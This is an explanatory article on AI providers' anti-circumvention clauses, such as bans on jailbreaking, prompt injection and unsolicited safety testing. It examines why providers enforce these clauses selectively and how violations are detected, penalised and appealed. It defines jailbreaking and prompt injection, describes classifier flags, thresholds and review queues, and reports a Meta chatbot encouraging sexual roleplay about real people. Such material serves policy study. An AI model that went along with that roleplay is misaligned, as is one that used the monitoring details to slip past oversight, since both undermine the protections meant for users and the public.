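# Selective enforcement of AI usage policies: why providers tolerate what their terms forbid, and what follows

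## What AI usage policies forbid and what providers let pass

Selective enforcement of AI usage policies means acting against some violations of a rule but not others of the same kind. A usage policy is an AI provider's list of forbidden and restricted uses, and it binds users through the terms of service. Most of its entries concern harm to other people, such as fraud or making weapons. The large providers also include an anti-circumvention clause, a rule against bypassing the provider's safeguards or restrictions. The best-known way to break it is jailbreaking, getting a model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent. A fraudster may jailbreak a chatbot to get help with a fraud, and a researcher may jailbreak it, sometimes with the same prompt, to test the safeguard.

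Ordinary users run such tests too. A user named Vanniall wanted to see whether Muse, a Meta chatbot, would stop a fan scenario that pushed boundaries. *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People* (Cole, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in November 2026, reported that Muse only encouraged her.

Suppose Vanniall had tried the same thing on a rival chatbot and then checked the rules to see whether her account was at risk. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which covers ChatGPT, forbids "unsolicited safety testing" without defining it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which covers Claude, bans erotic chats and intentionally bypassing guardrails, and she would have had to decide whether a person bypasses anything when the model complies from the start. Both companies reserve the power to cut off users who break the rules, but she could not have learned from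 either text how often they use it against someone like her.

### How a policy binds a user, and how it differs from a refusal

People don't have to sign a usage policy for it to apply to them. Microsoft (2025) treats use of its Copilot assistant as agreement to the terms of use, even by people who have no Microsoft account and never log in. SpaceXSI, formerly named xAI, makes the chatbot Grok. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) also form an agreement with anyone who accesses the service, and that agreement incorporates the separate usage policy. Anthropic's policy has the broadest scope. It applies to everyone who submits inputs, including end users of other companies' products built on Claude, some of whom will never have seen Anthropic's name.

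The policy is separate from the model's refusals, though the two are easy to confuse because both restrict what users can get from the model. A refusal blocks a request immediately, either because the developer has trained the model to decline it or because a filter around the model stops it. The policy concerns what the person did, and the company applies it to the account, perhaps weeks later.

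Providers block some uses that their policies allow and let through some that they forbid. Anthropic writes that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation", and in some fields where legitimate work often triggers the filters, it lets vetted users apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI forbids academic dishonesty, but a model that writes an essay on request cannot detect whether a student will hand it in. Users therefore cannot safely infer that a request is allowed because the chatbot did not refuse it. The fact that Muse continues the scenario is evidence about its safeguards, but hardly any evidence about what Meta permits.

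### The anti-circumvention clauses compared

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers the Google products that refer to it. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to both consumers and businesses. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* governs a model that people can download and run themselves, not the Muse chatbot, but it has a clause of the same kind.

| Provider and date | What the clause forbids | Permission or exceptions |
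|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, effective November 12, 2026 | Intentionally bypassing or interfering with "capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails", with jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples | "prior authorization from Anthropic" |
| OpenAI, effective November 20, 2026 | "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" | Case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions, for specific partners |
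| Google, last modified December 17, 2024 | "Circumvention of abuse protections or safety filters" | Google "may make exceptions", for example on educational or scientific grounds |
| Microsoft (Copilot), effective October 24, 2025 | "prompt-based manipulation" and "jailbreaking" | None in the code of conduct |
| SpaceXSI, effective August 14, 2026 | "Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection", and circumventing safeguards | Membership of an official red team, or "official written consent" |
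| Meta (Llama 4) | Intentionally circumventing or removing "usage restrictions or other safety measures" | None in the clause |

(Prompt injection means slipping instructions into the material that a model reads, so that it follows them in place of its proper ones.)

OpenAI is the only one of the six to name safety testing explicitly. Someone who asks ChatGPT fifty frank questions about self-harm to count how many it declines hasn't circumvented anything, but has still run a safety test that nobody at OpenAI asked for. SpaceXSI's ban on "adversarial prompting" may cover nearly as much, depending on what the company means by "adversarial".

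Both of OpenAI's lines appeared in its *Usage policies* (2025), effective October 29, 2025, and remain word for word in the version that took effect on November 20, 2026. In the newer version, OpenAI rewrote the entry just above them, on advice that requires a license, and added law enforcement to the entry just below, on national security. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), its own summary of the changes, mentions neither safety testing nor circumvention. Since the drafters edited the entries on both sides of the two lines, they seem more likely to have kept them deliberately than to have overlooked them, though the summary gives no reason.

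In the new version, OpenAI states that people may use its models for "model evaluation and benchmarking", but this probably does not narrow the ban on unsolicited safety testing a few paragraphs earlier. The permission appears in a section on training rival models and applies only "within these boundaries", which most naturally means the limits on using outputs as training material. However, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives dangerous answers is both a model evaluation and a safety test, so a careful reader could argue that it is permitted or that it is banned.

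Anthropic's policy has a similar trap. The November 12 version introduced a rule against sustained and needless cruelty toward the company's models, and *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) quotes the announcement as exempting "model testing and research". That exemption applies only to the cruelty rule, though a tester could easily take it for general permission. The clause on jailbreaking has no such exemption. Anthropic also allows security research, but this means using Claude to probe computer systems that the user owns or has the owner's permission to test. Claude belongs to Anthropic, so a person who wants to probe Claude itself still needs Anthropic's authorization.

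The clauses also differ on whether a failed attempt counts. Microsoft's more general policy for its services forbids attempting to jailbreak an AI system as well as succeeding. Google's help page on enforcement of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* lists attempts to get around safety protections among the signs of misuse. Anthropic's wording is less clear. "Bypass or interfere with" suggests that the attempt must have some effect on the guardrail. But one of the listed means is "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", which a user has done once the message is sent, however the model responds.

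Permission would settle most of these doubts, and at least one company has made it more formal. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) let people circumvent safeguards if they belonged to an official red team or had the company's "official blessing". By August 2026, xAI had replaced the blessing with written consent and added a separate ban on jailbreaking, with no exception, elsewhere in the document. Google's exceptions depend on its own judgment, so a tester who considers the work scientific may learn only afterwards that the company disagrees. OpenAI refers to "specific partners". These arrangements seem to suit a laboratory with a contact inside the company much better than someone in Vanniall's position.

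Red-teaming is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. Good-faith research is testing that aims to find and report flaws without causing harm. Much red-teaming is good-faith research, but some is not, such as when the tester plans to sell the results to criminals. The six clauses mostly apply regardless of the tester's purpose, and any exemptions tend to depend on whether the company has approved the tester. Google's clause does mention scientific considerations as something the company may weigh.

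### Tolerance and what resembles it

Suppose a hobbyist jailbreaks a chatbot in March and still has a working account in June. Someone on the provider's safety team may have read the transcript, recognized a violation and let it go. That would be tolerance in the strict sense, in which the provider knows about a violation and doesn't act on it, but hasn't given permission for it.

But perhaps nobody at the company noticed. Google's *Abuse monitoring* page for developers who build on Gemini describes automated systems that scan for violations, with possible review by staff if a project "consistently exhibits suspicious activity", so a single afternoon of odd activity may never reach a human reviewer. Or perhaps staff did look but could not tell whether the hobbyist had broken the rule, because its wording leaves that unclear. The benchmark on ChatGPT and the failed attempt on Claude are both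 ambiguous in this way.

A company tolerates a violation only when it knows about it and decides not to act, so tolerance excludes both violations it has not detected and conduct its policy does not clearly forbid. The risk to the user differs in each case. An undetected violation carries its full risk until the evidence is gone, and Google keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days to look for violations. Conduct that the policy leaves open can become clearly forbidden or clearly allowed when the company revises the text, which companies do often. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of that year's changes as clarifications of existing rules. Some of these changes moved restrictions on fake accounts and similar conduct from four sections into one. When a company tolerates a violation, it can start enforcing the rule at any time without changing the policy.

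It is sometimes unclear whether a company knows about a violation. If a classifier flags a prompt and no employee ever opens the flag, the company knows in one sense, because the information is on its servers, but it has made no judgment about that user. "Tolerance" seems too strong a word for what is really a backlog or a threshold. A harder case is a company that knows jailbreaking is common and chooses not to spend money on finding the people who do it. It has made a decision about violations in general without knowing about each one, so it probably tolerates jailbreaking as a practice. The individual jailbreaker is still undetected, and the company's general attitude offers them little reassurance.

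An outsider can't tell these cases apart, because all they see is an account that still works. Someone reading about another person's jailbreak also may not know whether that person had permission. OpenAI's exceptions and SpaceXSI's written consent are arrangements between the company and particular people, and third parties may not hear about them.

Published figures do not show how much providers tolerate. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, which is enough to show that usage policies are sometimes enforced. But a count of bans leaves out the violations that staff saw and left alone, which one would need to count to measure tolerance. According to the same page, Anthropic "may" act once it learns of a violation. This wording allows for tolerance but does not show that any took place.

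Google tells its users slightly more. On its help page, it promises to notify anyone whose violation it has confirmed, and adds that repeated violations may lead to restrictions. If Google keeps to this, a user who has heard nothing can infer that it has confirmed no violation. More likely, Google has not detected the conduct or has not settled whether it is a violation. But an outsider cannot check how faithfully Google follows this procedure.

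A suspension also doesn't prove much about how a company interprets its clause. Microsoft may revoke access to Copilot at its sole discretion and without notice, and SpaceXSI may end access for any reason, or for none where the law allows. A tester who loses an account under terms like these may never learn whether the testing was the cause.

Conduct falls in a gray zone when users cannot predict how a provider will treat it, either because the policy is unclear or because enforcement is uneven. Clearer drafting would reduce the uncertainty that comes from the text. For uneven enforcement, the usual proposal is a safe harbor, an advance commitment not to act against certain people if they meet stated conditions. A legal safe harbor is a promise or a law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action. A technical safe harbor is a provider's promise not to suspend or restrict researchers'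 accounts for good-faith testing. Tolerance can also leave researchers free to work, but it gives them no promise to rely on if the provider changes its mind.

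## Why a provider bans broadly and enforces selectively

A provider could shrink the gray zone by narrowing its anti-circumvention clause to the conduct it means to punish, or by punishing everything the clause covers. Economists and lawyers have studied the same choice in tax offices, banks and film studios, and they offer several reasons why an organization might do neither, though not all of them apply equally well to AI companies.

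### Why the text is broad

To write a narrow clause, the drafters would have to describe in advance which ways of testing a safeguard are harmless. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) analyzes when that effort is worthwhile. A rule, in his sense, has its content before people act, as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour does. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, gets its content afterwards, when somebody judges a particular case. Lawmakers do most of the work of defining a rule once, when they write it, but a standard requires somebody to do that work in each case. A precise rule therefore tends to be worth the effort when the same conduct recurs often.

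The frequency of jailbreaking alone would favor a precise rule, but the techniques keep changing, so a list of acceptable tests might be out of date before it had justified the work of writing it. Anthropic acknowledges that its drafters cannot foresee everything when it promises to revise its policy "as we learn about unanticipated risks". The usual result is a hybrid of a rule and a standard. The clause is worded as a rule and covers nearly all circumvention, harmless or not, but staff decide which violations matter, much as a judge would under a standard. This saves the provider drafting work and leaves users to guess what it will tolerate.

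Cost may not be the only reason to leave terms vague. The traditional explanations for vague contracts are that detail is expensive and that nobody can think of everything. *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1998) argues that a well-designed contract may be vague on purpose. When the parties cannot verify some part of each other's performance, it is often best for them to leave other parts unspecified, even parts they could verify. One reason, according to the economist Rasmusen's summary of the paper, is that a party exposed to the other's opportunism may want to keep something out of the contract to use as a threat.

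A provider faces this problem because it can easily verify whether a tester reported a jailbreak within 30 days, but usually cannot verify whether the tester also sold the prompt to someone else. If it promised never to suspend anyone who met the deadline, a criminal could sell the prompt on the first day, report it on the thirtieth, and be protected from suspension. A provider that has made no such promise can still close his account if it hears about the sale. The theory fits only partly, though. Bernheim and Whinston explain how vagueness can improve a contract between two parties, whereas a provider writes its terms alone. The anti-circumvention clause is also strict about what the user must not do, and leaves mainly the provider's response open.

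Johnston (2006) describes almost exactly this arrangement in *The Return of Bargain*. He found that many firms write strict standard terms and then give employees discretion to forgive customers who break them. Hospitals do this with unpaid bills, and stores do it with late returns. He also cites Tom Chiarella, a journalist who faced a $1,200 charge for a lost rental-car key. Chiarella took his complaint up to the regional manager, paid nothing for the key, and got a free two-week rental.

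Johnston's explanation is that firms cannot tell good customers from bad ones at sign-up. If a lender protected itself with harsher terms for everyone, it would drive away honest borrowers on low incomes, who take the terms seriously because they intend to keep them, while people who never meant to repay on time would sign anyway. Economists call this problem adverse selection. The lender does better with moderate terms and discretion over when to enforce them, so that it can forgive the borrower who lost a job and hold the opportunist to the contract. This also lets the lender take a chance on people with no credit history.

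Chatbot providers have a similar problem with new accounts. Asking everyone for identity papers and a statement of purpose would probably put off more curious hobbyists than fraudsters, who can use stolen papers. Instead, providers let most people sign up easily and decide later whom to keep. But a provider is less likely to earn gratitude by forgiving a violation, because the jailbreaker usually isn't told, whereas Chiarella knew that the company had waived the charge.

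### Violations that help the owner

In Johnston's examples the firm would still prefer that the customer had kept to the contract, but copyright owners are sometimes glad of the violation. Wu's *Tolerated Use* (2008) discusses the mass of online copying that technically infringes copyright but that owners leave alone. His Slate article of the same name (2007) describes Guyz Nite, a comic rock band that made a video entirely out of clips from the *Die Hard* films. 20th Century Fox's legal department ordered YouTube to take the video down, and its marketing department then offered to pay the band to put it back up.

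The same article shows how an owner can sort violations by their effect on its business. In 2001, lawyers for Warner Bros. sent threatening letters to teenagers who ran Harry Potter fan sites. By 2007, the woman who ran one of the largest sites was being invited to the film premieres, although the site still infringed copyright on a large scale. Erotic fan sites and large sites that sold unauthorized merchandise still received orders to stop.

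Wu blamed the breadth of copyright law on politics. Media companies are few and well organized and fans are not, so Congress does not narrow the law even where copyright owners have no use for it. This explanation does not apply to AI providers, which write their own policies and can narrow them whenever they like. A provider that forbids conduct it welcomes must have some other reason. Wu also proposed a "copyright no action policy", in which owners would state in advance which infringements they will not pursue, and an AI provider could publish a similar policy at any time.

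Software companies had a more commercial reason to let people copy. A program is often worth more to each user when many others use it, because users can exchange files and help one another. In *Software Piracy*, Conner and Rumelt (1991) modeled illegal copying as a way of adding users and found that a firm can sometimes earn more by leaving its program unprotected, and that its prices can also be lower. In *Selective Enforcement of Copyright as an Optimal Monopolistic Behavior*, Ben-Shahar and Jacob (2004) linked selective enforcement to barriers that keep competitors out. They considered it likely in software, where entering the market is expensive and copying is cheap.

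The argument about the number of users seems weak for jailbreaking. One person's jailbroken conversation does little to make a chatbot more useful to anyone else. The provider also pays for the computing behind every reply, whereas a pirated copy costs the publisher nothing to make. The argument about competitors is a little more plausible, because a user who can get a forbidden story out of a leading chatbot has less reason to pay for a permissive rival. At most, though, this would explain leniency toward people who want the forbidden output, rather than people who are testing the safeguard.

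### Where to spend a limited budget

Even a provider that wanted to enforce everything would have to decide where to look first. *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (Lando and Shavell, 2002) shows that it can be right to treat identical people differently. In its example, every taxpayer can gain $100 from a false deduction, the penalty is $1,000, and the tax office has enough staff to audit 6% of returns. If it spreads the audits evenly, the expected penalty is $60, so everybody cheats. If it announces that it will audit only people whose surnames begin with A to M, and 12% of them, that group faces an expected penalty of $120 and stops cheating. The others still cheat, but the same staff have deterred half the population instead of nobody.

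In the general case, let *p* be the probability of a penalty and *v(p)* the benefit to society of enforcing at that level rather than not at all. The return per unit of effort is *v(p)/p*, which peaks at a probability *p\**. Lando and Shavell proved that if the staff could manage only a lower probability, *P*, when covering everyone, the authority should enforce at *p\** against a share *P/p\** of the population and ignore the rest. In the tax example, *p\** is 10%, the lowest rate that deters anyone, so the office could cover 60% of taxpayers.

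They attach three conditions to this, and AI providers meet them poorly. First, people must know where the enforcer is concentrating its effort, or it won't deter them. Anthropic gives one such signal by writing that it "will" report child sexual abuse material to the authorities when it detects it, a firmer commitment than it makes about violations in general. Second, people must find it hard to leave the targeted group. Taxpayers rarely change their surnames to avoid an audit, whereas a fraudster can claim to be a researcher in one sentence. Third, the enforcer must be unable to add capacity at a constant cost, because otherwise enforcement that is worthwhile in one group would be worthwhile in all of them. Providers can probably add capacity this way more easily with automated filters than with human reviewers, who take time to find and train.

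Lando and Shavell try to explain uneven treatment of groups that break the law equally often. Most of a provider's choices are easier, because some violations do much more harm than others and obviously deserve more attention. The theory is needed only for the harder question of why one hobbyist loses an account and another doesn't.

In a separate paper, Shavell gave a reason for leniency even when violations are detected. A police officer on patrol can catch many types of offender with the same effort. In such cases, he found, penalties should be low for minor harms, rise with the seriousness of the act, and become extreme only for the worst. Automated monitoring that looks for many kinds of misuse in the same conversations resembles a patrol. A provider that watches closely for weapons requests will also come across many hobbyists, and by this reasoning it should punish them lightly even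 if it catches every one. Anthropic's list of possible responses, which runs from a warning to termination, allows for such a scale.

### A decision rule, with invented numbers

These considerations combine into a simple rule. A provider should act against a type of use when

*harm averted + deterrence gained > cost of review + lost revenue + lost information + damage from wrongful bans.*

Lost information is what the provider would have learned by letting the use continue. Damage from wrongful bans means the appeals, bad publicity and departing customers that follow from banning someone who did nothing wrong or did no harm. The harm on the left counts only as far as the provider cares about it or expects to pay for it. Lando and Shavell's authority counts harm to everyone, so a company that follows this rule may enforce less than society would want.

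Suppose a hobbyist, a safety researcher and a fraudster have each jailbroken the same chatbot. The hobbyist was curious, the researcher will report the flaw, and the fraudster wants help with fake invoices. The figures below, in dollars per account, are invented and only illustrate how the rule works.

| Invented figures | Hobbyist | Safety researcher | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm averted by a ban | 5 | 10 | 900 |
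| Deterrence gained | 15 | 10 | 300 |
| Cost of review | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Lost revenue | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lost information | 5 | 500 | 10 |
| Damage from a wrongful ban | 30 | 300 | 0 |
| Net result of a ban | −135 | −900 | +1,070 |

A provider that knew all this would ban the fraudster and leave the other two alone, although all three broke the same clause. The result for the researcher depends heavily on the $500 value given to the information. A researcher who posts a working jailbreak publicly before telling the company gives it less of a head start and exposes it to more harm, so the provider could easily have reason to ban that researcher too.

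Now suppose the provider cannot tell hobbyists, researchers and fraudsters apart. It has flagged 100 accounts, of which 85 belong to hobbyists, 5 to researchers and 10 to fraudsters. A reviewer can confirm from the transcripts that each user jailbroke the model, but not why. If the provider bans them all, it gains $10,700 from stopping the fraudsters and loses $15,975 on everyone else, leaving it $5,275 worse off than if it had done nothing. With these figures, a blanket ban pays only when fraudsters make up more than about 14% of the flagged accounts.

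The case for selective enforcement weakens when the possible harm is extreme. If one flagged account in a thousand belonged to someone who would otherwise cause $10 million of damage, banning all of them would avert an average of $10,000 of harm per account, far more than the cost of losing even a researcher. Providers therefore have reason to enforce strictly against everyone on subjects such as biological weapons, and to give legitimate specialists access after vetting them.

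For ordinary fraud, the provider could spend, say, another $40 per account checking payment records and later conversations. If the check were perfect, the provider would ban only the ten fraudsters and come out $4,900 ahead after paying for all the checks. A more realistic check might catch eight of the fraudsters and wrongly flag eight hobbyists and one researcher. The provider would still come out $920 ahead, so the check is worth running.

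The enforcement would still look arbitrary to outsiders. Eight hobbyists have lost their accounts, while 77 others who did the same thing, and two fraudsters, have kept theirs. The provider has followed a sensible rule throughout, but the eight could not have predicted their bans from other users' experience.

The provider also cannot easily help honest testers by publishing its criteria for leniency. If it announced that it spares people who describe their work as research, fraudsters would start describing theirs that way. The share of fraudsters among apparent researchers would rise, perhaps until leniency did more harm than good. A broad ban with unpublished exceptions avoids this problem, but it leaves honest testers without criteria they would have followed.

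### What tolerated testing brings in and what it costs

The $500 in the researcher's column represents testing, which providers already pay for. Anthropic's staff and outside experts test its models for jailbreaking and for misuse such as fraud, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*. Uninvited testers do similar work for free, and some will try things the invited testers did not think of. A provider can learn even from a tester who reports nothing, because the conversation is on its own servers, but only if a person or an automated system picks it out from the rest. If the provider bans the tester, he may switch to a rival's chatbot or a model on his own computer, where the provider can't see what he tries. Still, the more a provider spends on invited testing, the less it is likely to gain from each additional uninvited tester.

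Goodwill is harder to value. Warner Bros. lacked it when Heather Lawver, then 16, set up a site to fight what she saw as overly aggressive copyright enforcement. A provider that bans a well-liked researcher risks a similar backlash. But the goodwill in these stories came from visible generosity, such as the premiere invitations, and silent tolerance probably earns much less.

But a jailbreak that a tester publishes also works for criminals until the provider fixes the flaw. How much harm they do depends mostly on how fast the provider can fix it. If it takes a day, tolerating the tester does little harm. If the flaw is hard to fix, the provider has let the tester publish a jailbreak that will work for months. Tolerance may also weaken the rule, since people who see others break it without being punished may stop taking it seriously. A banned user may also point to the provider's past inaction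 in court.

Discretion also invites accusations of favoritism, and evidence from other industries suggests they can be justified. Johnston observed that extra benefits go to customers who complain, and that less well-informed customers can end up paying for them through higher prices. The legal scholar Manisha Padi studied mortgage lenders during the financial crisis of the 2000s. According to Omri Ben-Shahar's 2021 review of her work on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, the lenders had a clear right to foreclose on borrowers who fell behind, but often agreed to easier terms instead. Borrowers in affluent neighborhoods avoided foreclosure more often. In a field study, Meirav Furth-Matzkin found that stores accepted returns that broke their own policies, and did so more readily for white and affluent shoppers.

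Padi said she did not know the reasons for the gap. Richer borrowers may have had more realistic plans for repaying, or may have been more willing to fight. AI testers differ in similar ways. A professor with a contact at the company can show that her work is serious and can make trouble if the company ignores her. Vanniall, testing Muse on her own, would have found both harder. Some special treatment is at least public. Anthropic states that it may tailor its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers, so critics can see that these exceptions exist and debate them.

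### Strategy or too few staff?

All of this assumes that providers choose which violations to tolerate. Another explanation is that they miss most violations, cannot review most of what they flag, and would enforce the clause more evenly if they could. The Guyz Nite affair suggests that departments within a company may also want different things, and that the outcome may depend on which one gets to the case first.

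Harsher treatment for worse conduct would not show that a provider is lenient on purpose. A provider with a deliberate policy of leniency would ban fraudsters and leave hobbyists alone, but so would an overworked team that dealt with the most dangerous cases first and never reached the others. The provider's silence doesn't show which explanation is right either, because a company that tolerates testing on purpose would keep quiet to discourage copycats, and a company that can't keep up would hardly want to admit it.

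Better evidence would come from what a provider does after a reviewer confirms a violation. If it nearly always acts, the unevenness arises earlier, in detection and backlogs. If reviewers regularly confirm harmless jailbreaks and close the cases without action, the provider is tolerating them. Internal guidance on when to close such cases without action would be even stronger evidence. Changes in ban rates after a provider improved its detection system or hired more reviewers would also help. If limited capacity were the main cause, bans should have risen for hobbyists as well as for fraudsters, whereas if leniency were deliberate, the hobbyists' rate should have stayed about the same.

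Automated thresholds make it harder to tell whether a provider is lenient by choice or because its reviewers can't handle more cases. Johnston noted that credit-card companies, with millions of accounts, forgive by formula rather than negotiating with each customer, for instance by automatically extending more credit a set number of times. A provider that ignores an account's first few flags may also have decided to forgive occasional experiments, or it may have set the threshold to keep its reviewers' workload manageable. Records of how it chose the threshold would show which reason applied.

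Providers' published information supports parts of both explanations. Anthropic reported banning an average of nearly 8,000 accounts a day in the second half of 2025, so it has the means to ban people. But it may well be short of people who can tell a researcher from a fraudster by reading an ambiguous transcript and working out what the user was trying to do.

Anthropic describes its policy as "calibrated" to balance beneficial uses against potential harms. That is close to the decision rule above, but it refers to the text of the policy, not to which violations the company lets pass. In 2025 the company changed some of its rules after users told it that they were too broad and limited legitimate research and writing, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. At least some users had apparently followed the rules as written, which suggests that broad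 wording can do harm even if staff forgive harmless violations. A provider will also sometimes narrow a rule once it learns that the breadth is causing it problems.

The breadth of the clauses looks deliberate, because providers revise their policies often and have kept them broad. The gaps in enforcement probably come more from the difficulty of judging people's purposes than from a plan to encourage testing, though both could easily contribute. Outsiders could learn more from a study like Furth-Matzkin's that sent the same jailbreak from accounts that differ only in who the user claims to be. But OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing would probably cover the study, and a provider that gave permission would know that someone was checking how it treats people.

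## How a violation is detected, punished and appealed

A hobbyist might jailbreak a chatbot to see whether it will write a phishing email, a message that tricks people into giving up their passwords, and close the window once it does. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described what may happen next. Their descriptions are incomplete, but together they cover most of the path from the first automated check to an appeal.

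### From the message to the reviewer

On Claude, the hobbyist's conversation is checked by classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as fraud. These are themselves Claude models, either specially trained for the task or simply given instructions. Anthropic can run several at once, each to detect one type of harm, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). OpenAI also uses blocklists and hash-matching, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). Hash-matching compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images. A match is close to certain, but a phishing email is harder to judge because a company might want one to train its staff to spot fakes.

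A classifier usually produces a score, and the provider chooses the threshold at which that score triggers a flag. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent people. Neither company's description gives its thresholds.

The quickest response is to block the answer. The filter has to work within seconds, often from a single exchange, so it will stop some legitimate requests. Anthropic therefore tells users that a block is not in itself a sign of a violation. A user blocked by mistake may only have to rephrase the question.

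Penalties against the account depend more on what the user does over time. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that keeps a history of each account's violations and warns users that their accounts may be terminated. Anthropic warns API customers, who connect their own software to Claude, when violations across their whole account reach certain thresholds, according to its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. Without such thresholds, a business with 10,000 end users might get a warning every time one of them broke the rules.

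Some misuse is visible only across many actions. When Anthropic let Claude operate computers, it used what it calls hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes activity in stages until staff can see the overall pattern. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, this method flags users who may be doing harm, and the company acts against them if a review confirms the violations.

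OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence, gives the fullest description of human review. Trained staff read the flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of earlier behavior, because automated systems may miss the user's intent. They can find a violation, send the case for closer review, or set it aside as "low risk or non-violative". The "or" suggests that staff may drop a case because the risk is low, even if the user broke a rule. This is probably the closest OpenAI comes to describing tolerance in writing. But the company also says that such cases may be "deprioritized", which could mean that they wait in a queue without anyone ever deciding whether there was a violation. The hobbyist's phishing email could be dropped as low risk or left in the queue.

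It is also unclear how many flags receive human review. OpenAI's page on violence says that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations, but its general page on moderation, updated six days later, says only that OpenAI's team "may" review flagged content.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, are breaking a particular rule. Its classifier catches 95% of the violators and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. Because compliant accounts outnumber violators 999 to 1, the classifier flags 9,500 accounts correctly and 49,950 wrongly, so only about 16% of its flags are right.

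In general, if *b* is the share of accounts that violate the rule (the base rate), *d* the share of violators that the classifier detects, and *f* the share of innocent accounts that it flags, then

*share of flags that are right = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).*

The next table uses the same invented classifier but varies either how common the violation is or how many flags an account needs before the provider acts.

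| Invented case, 10 million accounts | Correct flags | False flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 violators, one flag | 9,500 | 49,950 | 16% |
| 100 violators, one flag | 95 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 violators, one flag | 95,000 | 49,500 | 66% |
| 10,000 violators, two independent flags | 9,025 | about 250 | 97% |

If violators keep breaking the rules, waiting for a second flag removes nearly all the false alarms and loses only 475 of the violators whom the first flag caught. A hobbyist who jailbreaks a chatbot once and stops will usually escape punishment.

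The 97% figure is too high because false alarms are not independent. A crime novelist or a nurse who asks about overdoses may set off the same classifier every week. If a tenth of the wrongly flagged accounts belonged to such people and always triggered a second flag, about 5,200 innocent accounts would meet the two-flag threshold, and the share of correct flags would fall to about 63%. These people need a reviewer who can see that the pattern is harmless, because more automated flags would make them look more suspicious.

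Reviewers cost money, though. The earlier decision rule used invented figures of $20 for each review and $1,070 for the net gain from banning a fraudster, or $1,090 before subtracting the cost of the review. Suppose that a tenth of the 10,000 violators are fraudsters and the rest are harmless. Reading all 59,450 single-flag cases would cost $1,189,000 and catch 950 fraudsters, and banning them would be worth $1,035,500. The provider would lose money even if its reviewers never made a mistake. Reading only the accounts with two independent flags would cost about $185,500 and leave the provider almost $800,000 ahead.

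As with blanket bans, extreme harm can justify a high cost. With only 100 violators, the provider would have to read about 50,000 cases to find 95 of them, at more than $10,000 per violator found. That is far too much to spend on catching someone who writes fake invoices, but it is worth spending to stop someone who would otherwise help carry out a mass killing. A provider with these costs would therefore review single flags for the most serious harms and wait for repeated flags on lesser ones.

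### The range of penalties

A provider can also reduce the damage from false alarms by choosing a milder response. The table lists the two companies' main options roughly in order of severity.

| Response | Effect on the user | Which company lists it |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Gets no answer, or a limited one, but keeps the account | Both |
| Warning | Learns that further violations may bring a penalty | Both |
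| Sharing restriction | Cannot share the conversation with others | OpenAI |
| Throttling | Can use the service only more slowly or less often | Anthropic |
| Limited access | Loses some services or features | Both |
| Suspension | Loses access, perhaps temporarily | Both |
| Termination | Loses the account | Both |

OpenAI considers the severity of a violation and any earlier violations when it chooses a response. For most problematic content, it typically warns the user or blocks the answer, and it bans people only "in a very limited set of circumstances", according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Uploading child sexual abuse material can lead directly to account termination. After a ban, OpenAI may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

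The hobbyist would probably get a warning, if anything. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists attempts to get around safety filters among the common reasons for a warning, which it describes as "a notice, not an immediate suspension". He could lose the account if he carried on. He cannot count on a warning first, because another OpenAI help page lists circumventing security or access restrictions as a possible ground for deactivation.

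Mild penalties suit automation because a mistaken warning does an innocent user little harm, while a mistaken termination may deprive them of years of conversations or the tool they work with. OpenAI reported that in 2024 manual review typically identified the individual violations that led to terminations. Under Anthropic's usage policy, the company needs only to suspect a violation to impose any penalty, up to and including termination.

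### Appealing a decision

Users banned by Anthropic can log in to their closed accounts and fill out an appeal form. On the same screen, they can delete the account or export their data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. OpenAI users appeal through a link in the notification email or an online form. OpenAI reported that in 2024 a human read the appeals against terminations.

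The user may not know what to argue against, because OpenAI says only that it "may" give details and reasons. Its appeal instructions ask for any relevant context, the dates of a suspected break-in and details of any unauthorized card charges. The last two should help someone whose account was hacked more than someone who disputes how a reviewer read a conversation.

A person who reverse-engineers a program on their own computer, taking it apart to see how it works, may ask a chatbot the same questions as someone looking for a way into another company's systems. The provider can see the questions but usually not who owns the program. If the ban notice gives only a broad category such as cyber abuse, the user has to guess which of perhaps hundreds of conversations to explain in an appeal.

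Complaints about such decisions are hard to assess from outside. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user whose appeal had been rejected without explanation denied doing what the company's email alleged and wanted at least to recover their data. A reply signed "Smith", from someone who had looked at the support case, suggested appealing again, but the user said the system would not allow it. The denial rests on the user's word, and someone who had broken the rules might well deny it too.

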